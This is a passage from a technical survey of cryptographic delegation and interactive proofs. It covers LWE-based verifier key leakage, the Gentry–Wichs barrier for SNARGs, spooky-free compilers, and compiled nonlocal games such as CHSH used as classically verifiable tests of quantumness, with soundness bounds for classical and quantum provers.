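A verifier that publishes its queries once will want to reuse them, which is dangerous if the prover learns whether each proof passed. For example, in the toy encryption scheme modulo 100, the secret key is 37, and a pair (c, u) decrypts to the bit given by rounding c + 37u to a multiple of 50. Suppose the prover is proving a true statement and knows that the verifier will accept if a certain answer decrypts to 1 and reject if it decrypts to 0.

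A dishonest server sends the pair (c, 1) for a number c of its choice. If c is 38, the verifier gets 75, which rounds to 50 if ties round down, so the bit is 1 and the proof passes. If c is 39, the verifier gets 76, which rounds to 100, so the bit is 0 and the proof fails. The server concludes from this change that 39 plus the key is 76, so the key is 37. It can find the key in about eight verdicts by halving the range each time.

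In a full LWE scheme, the key is a long list of numbers. A prover can recover them one at a time by sending ciphertexts with a 1 in a single position and zeros elsewhere. For 1,000 numbers of 40 bits each, this takes about 40,000 verdicts. The prover can then read every later query encrypted under that key and answer as if it had heard all the questions. Badrinarayanan and colleagues call this the verifier rejection problem. It affects their own scheme and the earlier ones with secret verification keys, which stay safe only if the client hides its verdicts or keeps generating new keys.

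### Proofs that anyone can check

Secret keys also prevent a server from convincing more than one client with the same proof. The client cannot solve this by publishing its keys, because the keys that decrypt the answers also decrypt the queries.

Kalai, Paneth and Yang got around this in 2019 by making it possible to compare answers without decrypting them. They put the encrypted queries in a common reference string, a public string that a trusted party generates once for everybody. They encoded the queries in groups with a bilinear map, which lets anyone multiply two hidden numbers once and check whether the result fits an equation. The verifier's tests are equations between the answers, so anyone can run them, although nobody can read the values. The soundness proof still recovers a few answers at a time and uses no-signalling to connect them. It also needs a new assumption about these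 groups, which is falsifiable but which cryptographers had studied much less than LWE.

In 2021 Choudhuri, Jain and Jin obtained public verification for all of P from LWE, with only polynomial hardness. They gave up the encrypted queries but kept the argument that moves from one step of the computation to the next. In outline, their prover does three things:

1. It runs the program and hashes the contents of the memory after every step to a short digest.
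2. It commits to the whole list of digests with one short string.
3. It gives a batch argument, which proves many NP statements at once with a proof not much longer than a proof of one of them. Here there is one statement for each step, namely that the program's rule leads from the previous digest to the next.

The public key for the commitment has two hidden positions, which nobody can identify from the key. Whoever generates the key together with a trapdoor can recover the digests at those positions from the prover's commitment. The verifier never uses the trapdoor, which appears only in the soundness proof. There, the hidden positions play the role of the encrypted queries.

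That proof begins with the digest of the initial memory, which the verifier can compute from the input. Suppose the hidden positions are 6 and 7, and the digest at position 6 is correct. The batch argument ensures that the step between them follows the program, so the digest at position 7 is also correct. We then change the hidden position 6 to 8. The prover cannot detect the change, so the digest at position 7 must remain correct, and the proof can continue to position 8. The proof for the modified triangle test worked in the same way.

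Brakerski, Holmgren and Kalai had already built batch arguments for NP in 2017, with secret verification and a statement fixed in advance. A batch argument is weaker than a short argument for NP because its length still grows with the length of one witness. Batch arguments are enough for P because the witness for a single step of a program is tiny, but the witness for an arbitrary NP statement may be as long as the proof one wants to avoid sending.

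### The theorem of Gentry and Wichs

A succinct non-interactive argument (SNARG) is a single short message that proves a statement, given a reference string generated beforehand. Unlike a SNARK, it does not need an extractor that recovers the witness. The 2011 theorem of Gentry and Wichs, mentioned earlier for SNARKs, rules out proving the adaptive soundness of a SNARG for all of NP by a black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption.

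A falsifiable assumption is a claim that no efficient attacker can win a particular game noticeably more often than a fixed rate. An efficient challenger runs the game and can recognize when the attacker has won. For factoring, the challenger multiplies two random primes, and the attacker wins by finding them, so the fixed rate is zero. For LWE, the challenger sends either noisy products or random numbers, and the attacker wins by guessing which, so the rate is one half. The knowledge assumptions behind many SNARKs have no such game, because they are claims that an extractor exists for every efficient prover.

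A black-box reduction is an efficient algorithm that wins the challenger's game whenever it can query a successful cheating prover. It sees only the prover's replies, so it must work for every successful cheating prover, including one that no real computer could run. Gentry and Wichs use such a prover.

They start from an NP problem whose true and false statements are hard to tell apart. One example uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The statement is that a given string is an output of the generator, and the witness is the seed. This statement is false for almost every truly random string, yet nobody can efficiently distinguish such a string from an output.

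The unlimited cheating prover picks a random false statement and attaches a short string π, chosen so that no efficient test can distinguish the pair from a true statement with an honest proof. The dense model theorem guarantees that such a π exists if proofs are short and if true statements are hard enough to distinguish from false ones. The verifier is an efficient test, so it accepts the pair. This prover therefore breaks the SNARG, and the reduction can use it to win the challenger's game.

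An efficient simulator can replace the unlimited prover by sampling a true statement together with its witness and sending the honest proof. Neither the reduction nor the challenger can distinguish the simulator from the unlimited prover, so the reduction must still win. Together, the reduction and the simulator form an efficient algorithm that breaks the assumption, so a black-box proof of security would disprove the assumption it rests on.

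The argument needs each condition of the theorem. If the challenger were not efficient, it might detect the impostor. If proofs were as long as witnesses, an honest proof could contain the witness, and no string paired with a false statement could pass for an honest proof. If the prover had to prove a statement fixed in advance, the reduction could choose a false one and request many proofs of it under different reference strings, and the impostor could not answer because it works only with true statements of its own choosing.

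### Witnesses that need little memory

Badrinarayanan and colleagues noticed that the theorem does not rule out delegation schemes for many interesting NP problems. Suppose a server claims that some of a million given numbers add up to a certain target. A witness is a list of a million decisions, each to include a number or leave it out. But a program that goes through the numbers in order, making each decision as it comes, needs to store little more than the running sum.

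If a nondeterministic program uses S bits of memory, an ordinary program can decide whether it accepts in time about 2ˢ by exploring all the memory states. Telling true statements from false ones therefore never takes longer than that, so Gentry and Wichs's argument does not rule out proofs of length polynomial in S. Badrinarayanan and colleagues constructed such proofs, with adaptive soundness and a secret verification key, from PIR with sub-exponential security.

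To do so, they had to replace the question of whether an intermediate value is correct, on which the soundness proofs for P depend, with the question of whether the computation can still reach acceptance from a given memory state. The new question has a definite answer whatever witness the prover may have.

The argument then works backwards from the last state, which accepts. If a state can reach acceptance and the step into it follows the program's rules, the state before it can reach acceptance too. Repeating this for each step shows that the initial state can reach acceptance, so a witness exists and the statement is true. Testing whether a state can reach acceptance takes time exponential in S, so the encryption must withstand attackers that can run for that long. The protocol never runs this test, and an honest prover who has a witness still finishes in time polynomial in the length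 of the computation.

### Short and long compilers without spooky strategies

Encryption that allows no spooky strategies would make the one-round compiler sound for every MIP, including those for NP. In 2017, Brakerski and colleagues asked whether such a compiler could also keep the messages short. They considered a broad class of constructions they call spooky-free compilers. Such a compiler encodes all the queries of an MIP and may use an encoding designed for that MIP alone. The decoded answers must meet the same condition as in spooky-free encryption.

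If long messages are allowed, a simple construction uses the colouring test on four vertices. For each query, the verifier generates four FHE key pairs, keeps one secret key at random and discards the other three. It encrypts the vertex under all four public keys. The prover applies its colouring formula to each ciphertext, and the verifier decrypts only the result for which it kept the key.

Replacing the three ciphertexts that the verifier will not decrypt with encryptions of the other three vertices shows why the prover cannot coordinate its answers. Nobody can notice the change, since nobody has the keys. The four ciphertexts now contain each of the four vertices once, in a random order, so they look the same whichever vertex the verifier asked about. The prover's reply in effect contains one colour for every vertex, and the verifier's choice only determines which colour the verifier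 reads. This is the same table of answers that an isolated prover brings. The prover commits to one table for each of the two queries before either question can make a difference, so it wins at most negligibly more often than 11/12 of the time.

However, the message contains a ciphertext for every possible query. In an MIP for a long computation, the number of possible queries is polynomial in the running time, so delegating saves the verifier no work.

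Brakerski and colleagues showed that, under a plausible hardness assumption about NP, no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can prove a spooky-free compiler secure if the compiler is short enough to delegate NP computations with communication n^α, for any constant α below 1. They could not apply Gentry and Wichs's theorem directly, because spooky-free compilers are only known to give arguments for statements fixed in advance.

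Their proof again uses an unlimited attacker and an efficient impostor, but it also needs a way to detect that the attacker's answers could not come from isolated provers. This requires knowing which false statement the answers support. If the attacker announced the statement, isolated provers could imitate it by announcing a true statement and answering honestly, and no efficient test could detect the difference. Brakerski and colleagues therefore build a fixed set of false statements into both the attacker and the test, and the test accepts only answers that support a statement from the set. Isolated provers almost always fail because the MIP is sound for every statement in the set. The impostor uses a set of true statements with known witnesses, and the reduction cannot distinguish the two sets.

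These results do not rule out reaching NP through a security proof that examines the cheating prover's program instead of treating it as a black box, or through a reduction that runs in exponential time. Brakerski and colleagues also note that they cannot rule out every argument for NP statements fixed in advance, since such an argument need not come from a spooky-free compiler.

### Succinct arguments for NP in 2025 and 2026

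SNARGs for all of NP exist in the random oracle model or under knowledge assumptions. In *Universal SNARGs for NP from Proofs of Correctness*, Jin, Kalai and colleagues (2024) distinguish these from a smaller group that uses indistinguishability obfuscation. Sahai and Waters built the first of that group in 2014, with soundness for statements fixed in advance. Waters and Wu (2024) then achieved adaptive soundness, assuming sub-exponentially secure obfuscation and one-way functions, and the hardness of factoring or discrete logarithms.

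This does not contradict Gentry and Wichs, because the reduction in the security proof may run in exponential time. With that much time, it can determine which statements are true and so detect the impostor. Jin and colleagues describe the schemes' remaining drawbacks. Obfuscation currently requires a combination of three hardness assumptions, nobody has based it on falsifiable assumptions that resist quantum computers, and the reference string is as long as the circuit that checks a witness.

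Jin and colleagues constructed one specific SNARG that is sound if a much weaker object exists, namely a two-message argument for NP in which the prover's message is short but the verifier's may be long and may depend on the statement. This argument must also have a short formal proof, in a standard system of propositional logic, that honest provers always pass. Given homomorphic encryption and batch arguments, breaking the SNARG's soundness for fixed statements would show that no such two-message argument exists. They also proved the SNARG sound under LWE and evasive LWE, a newer variant that is not falsifiable.

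Several later papers replace part of the cryptographic assumption. In *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, Guan and Yogev (2025) analyse Micali's construction with real hash functions and reduce its security for fixed statements to LWE and a new kind of commitment. In *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*, Hsieh, Jain and colleagues (2026) combine standard assumptions with the conjecture that a weak formal theory of arithmetic cannot prove certain statements about the difficulty of proofs.

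In *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, Chen and Jin (2026) extended the barrier to statements fixed in advance when the reference string is much shorter than the witness. For general SNARGs, their result rules out black-box reductions that choose all their queries to the cheating prover beforehand and make a number of queries that does not grow with the statement. Gentry and Wichs ruled out a broader class, but Chen and Jin observe that every known SNARG from polynomial hardness of standard assumptions has a reduction that makes only one query.

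*SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited* (Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) returns to the no-signalling approach and applies it to NP with exponentially long PCPs. The linear programme that rules out short no-signalling proofs for NP does not rule out these longer ones, because it becomes exponentially large when there are exponentially many possible queries. Each query must be long enough to name one of exponentially many positions, but the answer can still be short.

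The candidate from Devadas and colleagues is sound for statements fixed in advance if LWE is hard and a conjecture about polynomials over the real numbers holds. The conjecture, which they have not proved, says that one particular polynomial can be written as a sum of multiples of certain others with coefficients that are not too large. It is purely mathematical, so no faster algorithm or larger computer could make it false. The security proof uses the cheating prover's program itself, so the theorem of Gentry and Wichs does not apply to it.

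## Compiling nonlocal games by questioning one player at a time

In every compiler described so far, the verifier sends the prover all the encrypted questions before receiving any answers. Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game*, proposed a compiler in which the verifier waits for each answer before asking the next question. This sequential compiler turns a nonlocal game into a compiled game, in which a single prover plays each player's part in turn and the verifier encrypts every question but the last. Spooky strategies no longer help an efficient classical prover, which can win at most negligibly more often than separated classical players. A quantum prover can still do as well as separated quantum players, so a classical verifier can use the compiled game to test whether a device is quantum.

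### Testing a single device

Suppose a company sells access to a quantum computer over the internet, and a customer with an ordinary computer wants evidence that the machine is quantum. The customer could ask it to factor a large number. The answer is easy to check, but in 2022 Kalai and colleagues thought factoring would take millions of high-quality qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. The customer could instead ask for samples from a distribution that classical computers seem unable to imitate. Machines available at the time could produce such samples, but checking them took a classical computer exponential time.

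The CHSH game needs only two entangled qubits and a trivial check. If two devices that cannot communicate win well over 3/4 of many rounds, they are not classical. Physicists have run such experiments with devices placed far apart, but a customer using one machine over a network cannot separate its parts.

The one-round compiler does not solve this problem, because a classical prover can use a spooky strategy to win CHSH more often than honest quantum players do. Semantic security limits a classical prover only to the no-signalling value, but the customer needs a protocol that limits it to the local value.

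### Four messages

For CHSH, the compiled game has four messages:

1. The verifier draws random bits x and y, encrypts x and sends the ciphertext.
2. The prover returns an encrypted answer, which decrypts to a bit a.
3. The verifier sends y unencrypted.
4. The prover replies with an unencrypted bit b.

The verifier decrypts a and accepts if a XOR b = x AND y.

The prover can't use x when it answers y because x is encrypted, and it can't use y when it answers x because the verifier sends y only after receiving that answer. If the verifier sent y along with the encrypted x, the prover could win every time, even against the toy encryption scheme modulo 100. It would choose b = 0, so a would need to equal x AND y. It would then return an encryption of 0 if y = 0, or the ciphertext of x unchanged if y = 1.

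In the sequential protocol, the prover sends its first answer, a, before it learns y. *A bound on the quantum value of all compiled nonlocal games* (Kulpe, Malavolta and colleagues, 2024) points out that the distribution of a therefore cannot depend on y. This holds even for a prover with unlimited computing power, whereas the protection of x depends on the encryption.

The one-round compiler gives the prover both encrypted questions before the prover has to fix either answer. Natarajan and Zhang note that the spooky attack exploits this by computing both answers together from both ciphertexts.

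### Measuring a qubit according to an encrypted question

The honest prover prepares an entangled pair of qubits and keeps both, treating one as Alice's and the other as Bob's. It then follows the quantum strategy for CHSH given earlier. Bob's part is easy because the prover knows y when it measures his qubit. Alice should measure at angle 0 if x = 0 and at π/4 if x = 1, but the prover has only an encryption of x. Measuring at π/4 gives the same result as applying a standard operation called a Hadamard gate and then measuring at 0. The prover must therefore apply a Hadamard gate exactly when x = 1, without learning x.

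Quantum homomorphic encryption makes this possible. Mahadev and Brakerski each published a scheme in 2018 that lets a quantum computer run quantum programs on data that a classical client has encrypted.

In Mahadev's scheme, two random bits r and s scramble each qubit. If r = 1, the qubit's 0 and 1 components swap, and if s = 1, its 1 component changes sign. The scrambled qubit looks completely random to anyone who does not know r and s. A ciphertext consists of the scrambled qubit and encryptions of r and s under a classical homomorphic scheme.

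Some gates are easy to apply to such a ciphertext. For example, a Hadamard gate turns a swap into a sign change and vice versa, so the prover can apply it to the scrambled qubit and then exchange the encryptions of r and s.

A Hadamard gate that depends on an encrypted bit is harder to apply. Kalai and colleagues build it from easy gates and one Toffoli gate, which flips a third bit if the first two are both 1. When the prover applies a Toffoli gate to scrambled qubits, it also causes some unwanted flips. To undo one of these, the prover must flip one qubit if another qubit and a scrambling bit c are both 1, but it has only an encryption of c.

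Mahadev solved this with a trapdoor claw-free function, which is a pair of easily computed functions f₀ and f₁. A claw is a pair of inputs u₀ and u₁ with f₀(u₀) = f₁(u₁). Claws are easy to find with a secret trapdoor but hard to find without it. From the encryption of c, the prover can derive a pair of functions for which the first bits of u₀ and u₁ in every claw are equal if c = 0 and different if c = 1. The prover then takes four steps.

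1. It prepares a superposition of all inputs u and computes f₀(u) where the first qubit is 0 and f₁(u) where it is 1.
2. It measures the output. Only one claw remains, with u₀ attached to the value 0 of the first qubit and u₁ attached to the value 1.
3. It XORs the first bit of the attached input into the second qubit. Compared with u₀, the input u₁ adds an extra flip exactly when c = 1, which is the flip the prover wanted. The first bit of u₀ itself becomes part of the scrambling.
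4. It measures the attached input in a way that does not reveal whether it was u₀ or u₁, and updates the encrypted scrambling bits with the help of an encryption of the trapdoor.

The prover does this three times for the Toffoli gate. It then measures Alice's qubit, which gives either a or its opposite, depending on r. It sends this bit together with the encryption of r, and the verifier uses its key to recover a.

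### Preserving entanglement with a qubit outside

For a compiled game, the encrypted answer must also stay correlated with Bob's qubit. Giving every answer the right distribution does not guarantee this. In the CHSH strategy, Alice answers 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever her question is. A scheme that returned an encryption of a fresh coin toss would reproduce that distribution, but the prover would win only half the time because the coin toss would be independent of Bob's qubit.

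Kalai and colleagues therefore require correctness with auxiliary input. Suppose a computation acts on a register A that is entangled with another register B. The joint state of the answer and B must be almost the same whether one runs the computation directly or runs it homomorphically and decrypts the result, so that no measurement can distinguish the two cases with more than negligible advantage.

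Mahadev's and Brakerski's schemes meet this requirement because they work gate by gate. Each gate changes only the qubits it acts on and some scratch qubits, so Bob's qubit is unchanged. The honest prover therefore wins compiled CHSH with probability cos²(π/8) ≈ 0.854, up to a negligible error.

### A classical prover that wins too often reveals the first question

Suppose an efficient classical prover wins compiled CHSH with probability w. We can use it to guess x from the ciphertext alone. We give it the ciphertext, wait for its encrypted answer and save its complete state, including any random bits it will use later. We send y = 0 and record the reply b₀. Then we rewind the prover by restoring the saved state, send y = 1 and record the reply b₁. Our guess for x is b₀ XOR b₁.

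The first answer a is the same in both continuations, because the prover gave it before they diverged. The prover wins the first continuation if a = b₀ and the second if a = b₁ XOR x. If our guess is right, these conditions are the same, so the prover wins both or loses both. If our guess is wrong, the prover wins exactly one.

In the real protocol, the verifier chooses between the two continuations at random. If we guess x correctly with probability g, the prover's winning probability w is therefore at most g + (1 − g)/2 = (1 + g)/2. Rearranging gives g ≥ 2w − 1.

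A classical prover that always won would reveal x every time, and one that won with the quantum prover's probability of 0.854 would reveal it about 71 per cent of the time. Under semantic security, no efficient algorithm can guess x with probability more than negligibly above 1/2, so the classical prover can win with probability at most 3/4 plus a negligible amount.

The obstacle that blocked a proof for the one-round compiler does not arise here, because we never need to decrypt a. The two replies b₀ and b₁ are enough, and the prover sends both unencrypted.

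### The list of replies as shared randomness

The same method works for other two-player games. In *Computational Bell Inequalities*, Merkulov and Arnon (2025) rewind the prover to ask it every possible second question and list its replies. They then show how separated players could use this list to imitate the prover.

Before the game, Alice and Bob run the prover on an encryption of some fixed question and list its replies to every possible second question. When Bob receives y, he looks up the reply to y. When Alice receives x, she picks a run at random, with the appropriate probabilities, from all those in which the first question is x and the prover's replies match the shared list. She then decrypts the first answer from that run and gives it as her own. Finding such a run might take her an enormous amount of time, but a local strategy has no limit on computing power.

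If the list had the same distribution for every x, Alice and Bob's answers would have the same joint distribution as the prover's. Semantic security makes the list's distribution almost the same for every x. Otherwise, an attacker could learn about an encrypted question by running the prover on the ciphertext, rewinding it to collect the list, and checking which question makes that list more likely. Alice and Bob therefore win almost as often as the prover. Since they cannot exceed the game's local value, the prover can exceed it only by a negligible amount.

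This version of the proof needs the number of second questions to be small, because the attacker must run the prover on each of them and also needs a table giving its guess at the first question for every possible list of replies. CHSH has only four possible lists. With 20 second questions and two possible replies to each, there are about a million lists, and with 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰.

### Games with many second questions

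Kalai and colleagues' original proof avoids the list. Alice and Bob share a copy of the prover, saved after it answered an encryption of some fixed first question. Bob sends it his question y and repeats its reply. Alice receives x, works out how often each possible answer would win against Bob's replies to the second questions that can accompany x, and gives the one that would win most often.

We can see that these players do almost as well as the prover by considering an attacker who has two candidate questions and a ciphertext of one of them. The attacker saves the prover's state after its reply to this ciphertext and simulates one game for each candidate, using Alice's and Bob's strategies. If Alice and Bob win exactly one game, the attacker guesses that game's candidate. Otherwise it guesses at random.

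When the candidate is the encrypted question, Alice's best answer does at least as well as the answer the prover gave under encryption. When it is the other question, Alice and Bob play as they would in a real game. So if their probability of winning a real game were ε lower than the prover's, the attacker would guess correctly with probability at least 1/2 + ε/4.

The attacker can estimate how well an answer does from a sample of second questions, so its running time no longer depends on how many second questions there are. But it still tries every possible first answer and stores a sample for every possible first question. If the first question and answer have n and m bits, this takes time proportional to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ, and the encryption must withstand attackers of that size. For CHSH this factor is only 4. For longer messages, the verifier needs larger keys and encryption with sub-exponential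 security, similar to Kalai, Raz and Rothblum's approach for no-signalling proofs. Kalai and colleagues note that some games avoid the dependence on n, such as those in which the two questions are independent.

### Why a quantum prover cannot be rewound

The honest quantum prover wins about 85 per cent of the time without revealing x. The argument against classical provers does not apply to it because nobody can collect its replies to both possible second questions after the same first answer.

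To answer y = 0, the prover measures Bob's qubit at π/8. This leaves the qubit pointing at π/8 or at a right angle to it, whatever its state was before. We cannot copy the qubit beforehand, because quantum mechanics does not allow copying an unknown state. If we then ask y = 1, the prover measures the changed qubit at −π/8. The angle between the two measurements is π/4, so the answers agree with probability cos²(π/4) = 1/2 whether x is 0 or 1, and their XOR is uniformly random and independent of x.

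Restarting the prover does not help either. A classical prover with the same random bits would repeat its first answer, but a quantum prover's first measurements give new random results each time. The two replies would then come from different runs, possibly with different values of a.

The proof therefore sets no limit on dishonest quantum provers, and Kalai and colleagues left open whether they could win compiled CHSH more than 85 per cent of the time. Natarajan and Zhang later showed that they can exceed this rate by at most a negligible amount.

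### Repetition and more players

A single round of compiled CHSH gives little evidence that the prover is quantum, since a classical prover can win three times out of four. If the verifier plays a thousand rounds one after another and requires 800 wins, the honest quantum prover passes and an efficient classical prover fails, each with probability above 99 per cent.

Playing the rounds in parallel would save messages, but in some interactive protocols parallel repetition does not reduce a cheater's chances. For two-player games of fixed size, Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by compiling the repeated game itself. The chance that isolated classical players reach the required number of wins shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the same limit holds for the compiled game under ordinary polynomial security.

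When the second questions are random and independent of the first, as in CHSH, the protocol can be reduced to two messages. The prover computes the second questions itself by hashing the conversation so far, so it still has to fix its first answers before it learns the second questions. The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle. The game needs many parallel rounds, because with one round a prover could try different first answers until the hash gave a convenient second question y.

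The compiled version of a k-player game has 2k messages. The verifier encrypts the first k − 1 questions under separate keys and waits for each answer before it sends the next question. It sends the last question unencrypted. The honest prover holds all k parts of the players' entangled state and measures them one after another. The soundness proof replaces the prover's roles with local players one at a time. It requires encryption that withstands attackers whose size is exponential in the total length of the first k − 1 questions and answers.

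### Compilers from other cryptographic tools

Bacho, Kulpe and colleagues report in *Compiled Nonlocal Games from any Trapdoor Claw-Free Function* that only two ways are known to build quantum homomorphic encryption for a classical client. One assumes that LWE is hard, and the other combines indistinguishability obfuscation with a special kind of claw-free function. Their compiler works with any trapdoor claw-free function.

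*Classically-Verifiable Quantum Advantage from a Computational Bell Test* (Kahanamoku-Meyer, Choi and colleagues, 2021) explains one such function, which squares numbers modulo a product N of two primes. If N = 77 and the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 38, then 2 and 9 form a claw, because their squares both leave remainder 4. Anyone who finds this claw can factor 77, because 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 + 2 = 11. The factors are the trapdoor, because anyone who knows them can easily find both square roots of 4 in this range.

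Bacho and colleagues build on a protocol from 2009 in which the verifier sends the prover single qubits, each at a random angle that only the verifier knows. The verifier then tells the prover how to measure, using the secret angles to disguise the instructions. Bacho and colleagues keep the verifier classical by having the prover prepare the qubits itself. The prover creates a superposition of the two inputs of a claw and measures all but one qubit. The remaining qubit's angle depends on both inputs, and the verifier can compute this angle with the trapdoor but the prover cannot. Three repetitions produce one of eight angles. Bacho and colleagues also adapted the 2009 protocol to act only on Alice's part of the entangled state.

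This compiler needs more rounds than the original, and the verifier's work grows with the size of Alice's quantum computation. In return, it can rely on any of several assumptions, including LWE and the hardness of certain problems related to factoring and discrete logarithms. Quantum computers can solve some of these problems, but a test of quantumness only has to stop classical cheaters. Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues make the same point about their own test, which resembles compiled CHSH but has six messages.

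That test did not start from a nonlocal game, but Merkulov and Arnon connect it to one by extracting a "virtual" first question and answer from the early part of the conversation. Their analysis uses the cryptographic assumption only to show that the prover cannot guess the virtual question well. It also covers protocols that leak part of the question. For example, in the CHSH argument above, a prover who could guess x with probability 1/2 + κ would win with probability at most 3/4 + κ/2.

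*A computational test of quantum contextuality, and even simpler proofs of quantumness* (Arora, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) extends the sequential method to contextuality games, which have only one player. The referee asks the player to measure several compatible quantities, meaning that measuring one does not disturb the others. The same quantity can appear in different combinations. A classical player must give it the same predetermined value each time, and in some games a quantum player can win more often than this allows. Before this paper, nobody could enforce this consistency on a device without assumptions about its inner workings.

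The verifier encrypts the first question and asks the second in the clear, but both measurements act on the same quantum system, which is still encrypted after the first answer. Giving the device the key would let it read the first question, and encrypting the second question too would let it coordinate its answers inside the encryption. Arora and colleagues instead have the device encrypt its state again in a way that lets the verifier release a key for the state without revealing the first question to a classical cheater. They prove this secure under LWE in a random oracle model that allows quantum queries.

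The new test still has four messages. For games with two quantities per question, it changes a winning probability of v to (1 + v)/2, up to a negligible error, for both classical and quantum players. These games include two-player nonlocal games, so for CHSH the classical limit would be 0.875 and the quantum prover would reach about 0.927. This gap is half as large as in the original compiler, so the verifier would need more repetitions to distinguish a quantum prover from a classical one.

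### Running a compiled game on hardware

Compiled CHSH demands much more of a quantum computer than the original game, in which each player needs one qubit. Kalai and colleagues estimate that the prover needs slightly more than 3p qubits, where p is the combined length of the claw-free function's input and output. If p were 2,000 bits, the prover would need about 6,000 qubits. Shorter keys would reduce this number, but once a classical computer can break the encryption, winning the game no longer proves that a device is quantum. Kalai and colleagues asked whether some nonlocal game has a player who needs only the easy gates. If so, the prover could play that role under encryption without evaluating claw-free functions.

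Arora and colleagues wrote in 2024 that running such a test experimentally would be a milestone, because it would be the first demonstration of quantum advantage that a classical computer could check efficiently. The later papers by Merkulov and Arnon and by Bacho and colleagues are theoretical, and it is unclear whether anyone has since run a compiled game on hardware.

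## How far a quantum prover can cheat in a compiled game

The limit on classical provers is enough to test whether a machine is quantum, but a verifier who knows that the machine is quantum and does not trust it also needs a limit on quantum provers. The 2022 paper by Kalai and colleagues left open whether a single quantum prover can win a compiled game more often than separated entangled players. Natarajan and Zhang note that the paper did not even rule out a quantum prover winning compiled CHSH every time, as no-signalling players can.

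### A sum of squares for separated players

Natarajan and Zhang settled the question for CHSH in 2023. They adapted a standard proof that separated players cannot exceed Tsirelson's bound. The proof expresses the gap between the players' score and the bound as a sum of squares.

The proof writes answers as signs, with +1 for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1. Let A₀ and A₁ be Alice's signed answers to the questions 0 and 1, and B₀ and B₁ Bob's. The players win with probability 1/2 + S/8, where S is the sum of four correlations that Rohrlich and Popescu studied, that is, the average of

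A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁.

Now define

q₁ = A₀ − (B₀ + B₁)/√2 and q₂ = A₁ − (B₀ − B₁)/√2.

Each signed answer squares to 1, so multiplying out gives

q₁² + q₂² = 4 − √2·(A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁).

The average of a square is never negative, so S is at most 4/√2 = 2√2. The players therefore win with probability at most 1/2 + √2/4 = cos²(π/8) ≈ 0.854.

In quantum mechanics, the four symbols are matrices that represent measurements, and the order in which they are multiplied can matter. Alice's matrices commute with Bob's (A₀B₀ = B₀A₀, for example) because the two players measure different particles, but B₀B₁ and B₁B₀ may differ. Expanding q₁² gives the cross term (B₀B₁ + B₁B₀)/2, and expanding q₂² gives the same term with a minus sign, so the two cancel.

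### The cross term under encryption

The cancellation requires Bob's particle to be in the same state whichever question Alice received. In the compiled game, one prover makes both measurements in turn, and the state it holds when it answers y may depend on the encrypted x.

Natarajan and Zhang therefore average q₁² and q₂² over different runs. For q₁², they use the runs with x = 0, take the decrypted first answer as A₀, and measure (B₀ + B₁)/√2 on the state the prover holds after giving that answer. For q₂², they use the runs with x = 1 in the same way. The resulting averages, D₀ and D₁, cannot be negative.

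Let c₀ be the average of B₀B₁ + B₁B₀ after an encrypted 0, and c₁ the average after an encrypted 1. The cross terms no longer cancel exactly, and the prover's winning probability becomes

cos²(π/8) + (c₀ − c₁)/(16√2) − (D₀ + D₁)/(8√2).

A single prover can beat separated players only if c₀ is larger than c₁. The two are equal for separated players because nothing Alice does can change the average of a quantity that Bob could measure. When there is only one prover, the encryption has to keep them equal.

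B₀B₁ + B₁B₀ is the quantum counterpart of b₀ XOR b₁, the value used to detect the classical cheater. If a prover's replies to both values of y are fixed, it equals 2 when the replies agree and −2 when they differ. A prover that always won would have to give equal replies after an encrypted 0 and opposite replies after an encrypted 1, so c₀ would be 2 and c₁ would be −2. The honest quantum prover's two measurements are at an angle of π/4, so c₀ and c₁ are both 0.

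Nobody can collect both replies from one run of a quantum prover, but an attacker can test for a difference between c₀ and c₁ without collecting either. A standard circuit for this uses one extra qubit in a superposition of 0 and 1. In place of each measurement it uses a reversible operation that flips the sign of the state wherever the reply would be 1. If the extra qubit is 1, the circuit applies the operations for y = 1 and y = 0, one after the other. A suitable measurement of the extra qubit then gives 0 with probability 1/2 + c/4, where c is c₀ or c₁ depending on the encrypted question. (Natarajan and Zhang use a more general procedure that can also measure sums and squares of the prover's measurements.)

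The attacker runs the prover on a ciphertext, ignores the encrypted reply, applies this circuit and guesses x = 0 if the result is 0. The guess is right with probability 1/2 + (c₀ − c₁)/8. If the prover wins with probability cos²(π/8) + ε, the formula above implies that this probability is at least 1/2 + 2√2·ε. A prover that won 90 per cent of the time would let the attacker guess x correctly at least 63 per cent of the time. Semantic security allows the attacker only a negligible advantage over random guessing, so ε must be negligible.

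The attacker in this argument is a quantum computer, so the encryption must withstand quantum attacks, which rules out claw-free functions based on factoring.

Natarajan and Zhang gave another proof, based on an argument by Rohrlich. It too shows that a prover that wins too often could be used to build a measurement that reveals x. Brakerski, Gheorghiu and colleagues independently found the same bound in 2023 for a family of protocols that includes compiled CHSH and the test by Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues.

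### Games decided by the XOR of two answers

The proof for CHSH relies on each of its squares containing only one of Alice's answers. A square containing A₀ + A₁ would have no meaning in the compiled game, because each run has only one encrypted question. Natarajan and Zhang explain that nobody can obtain the sum by combining Alice's measurements either, since their results are encrypted and adding them would require the key.

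They conjectured that the method nevertheless extends to all XOR games, in which each player answers with one bit and the rule depends only on the XOR of the two bits. The triangle test is such a game. Number the corners 1, 2 and 3, with 1 following 3, and suppose Alice receives corner i while Bob receives either i or the next corner. The winning probability is 1/2 + T/12, where T is the average of the sum of Aᵢ(Bᵢ − Bᵢ₊₁) over the three corners. With qᵢ = Aᵢ − (Bᵢ − Bᵢ₊₁)/√3, multiplying out gives

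q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + (B₁ + B₂ + B₃)²/3 = 6 − (2/√3)·T.

T is therefore at most 3√3, and the winning probability is at most 1/2 + √3/4 = cos²(π/12) ≈ 0.933. Three of the squares contain one of Alice's answers each, and the fourth contains only Bob's. In the compiled game, all the cross terms in these squares are the same whichever corner is encrypted, because an attacker could estimate them from Bob's measurements and use any difference to break the encryption.

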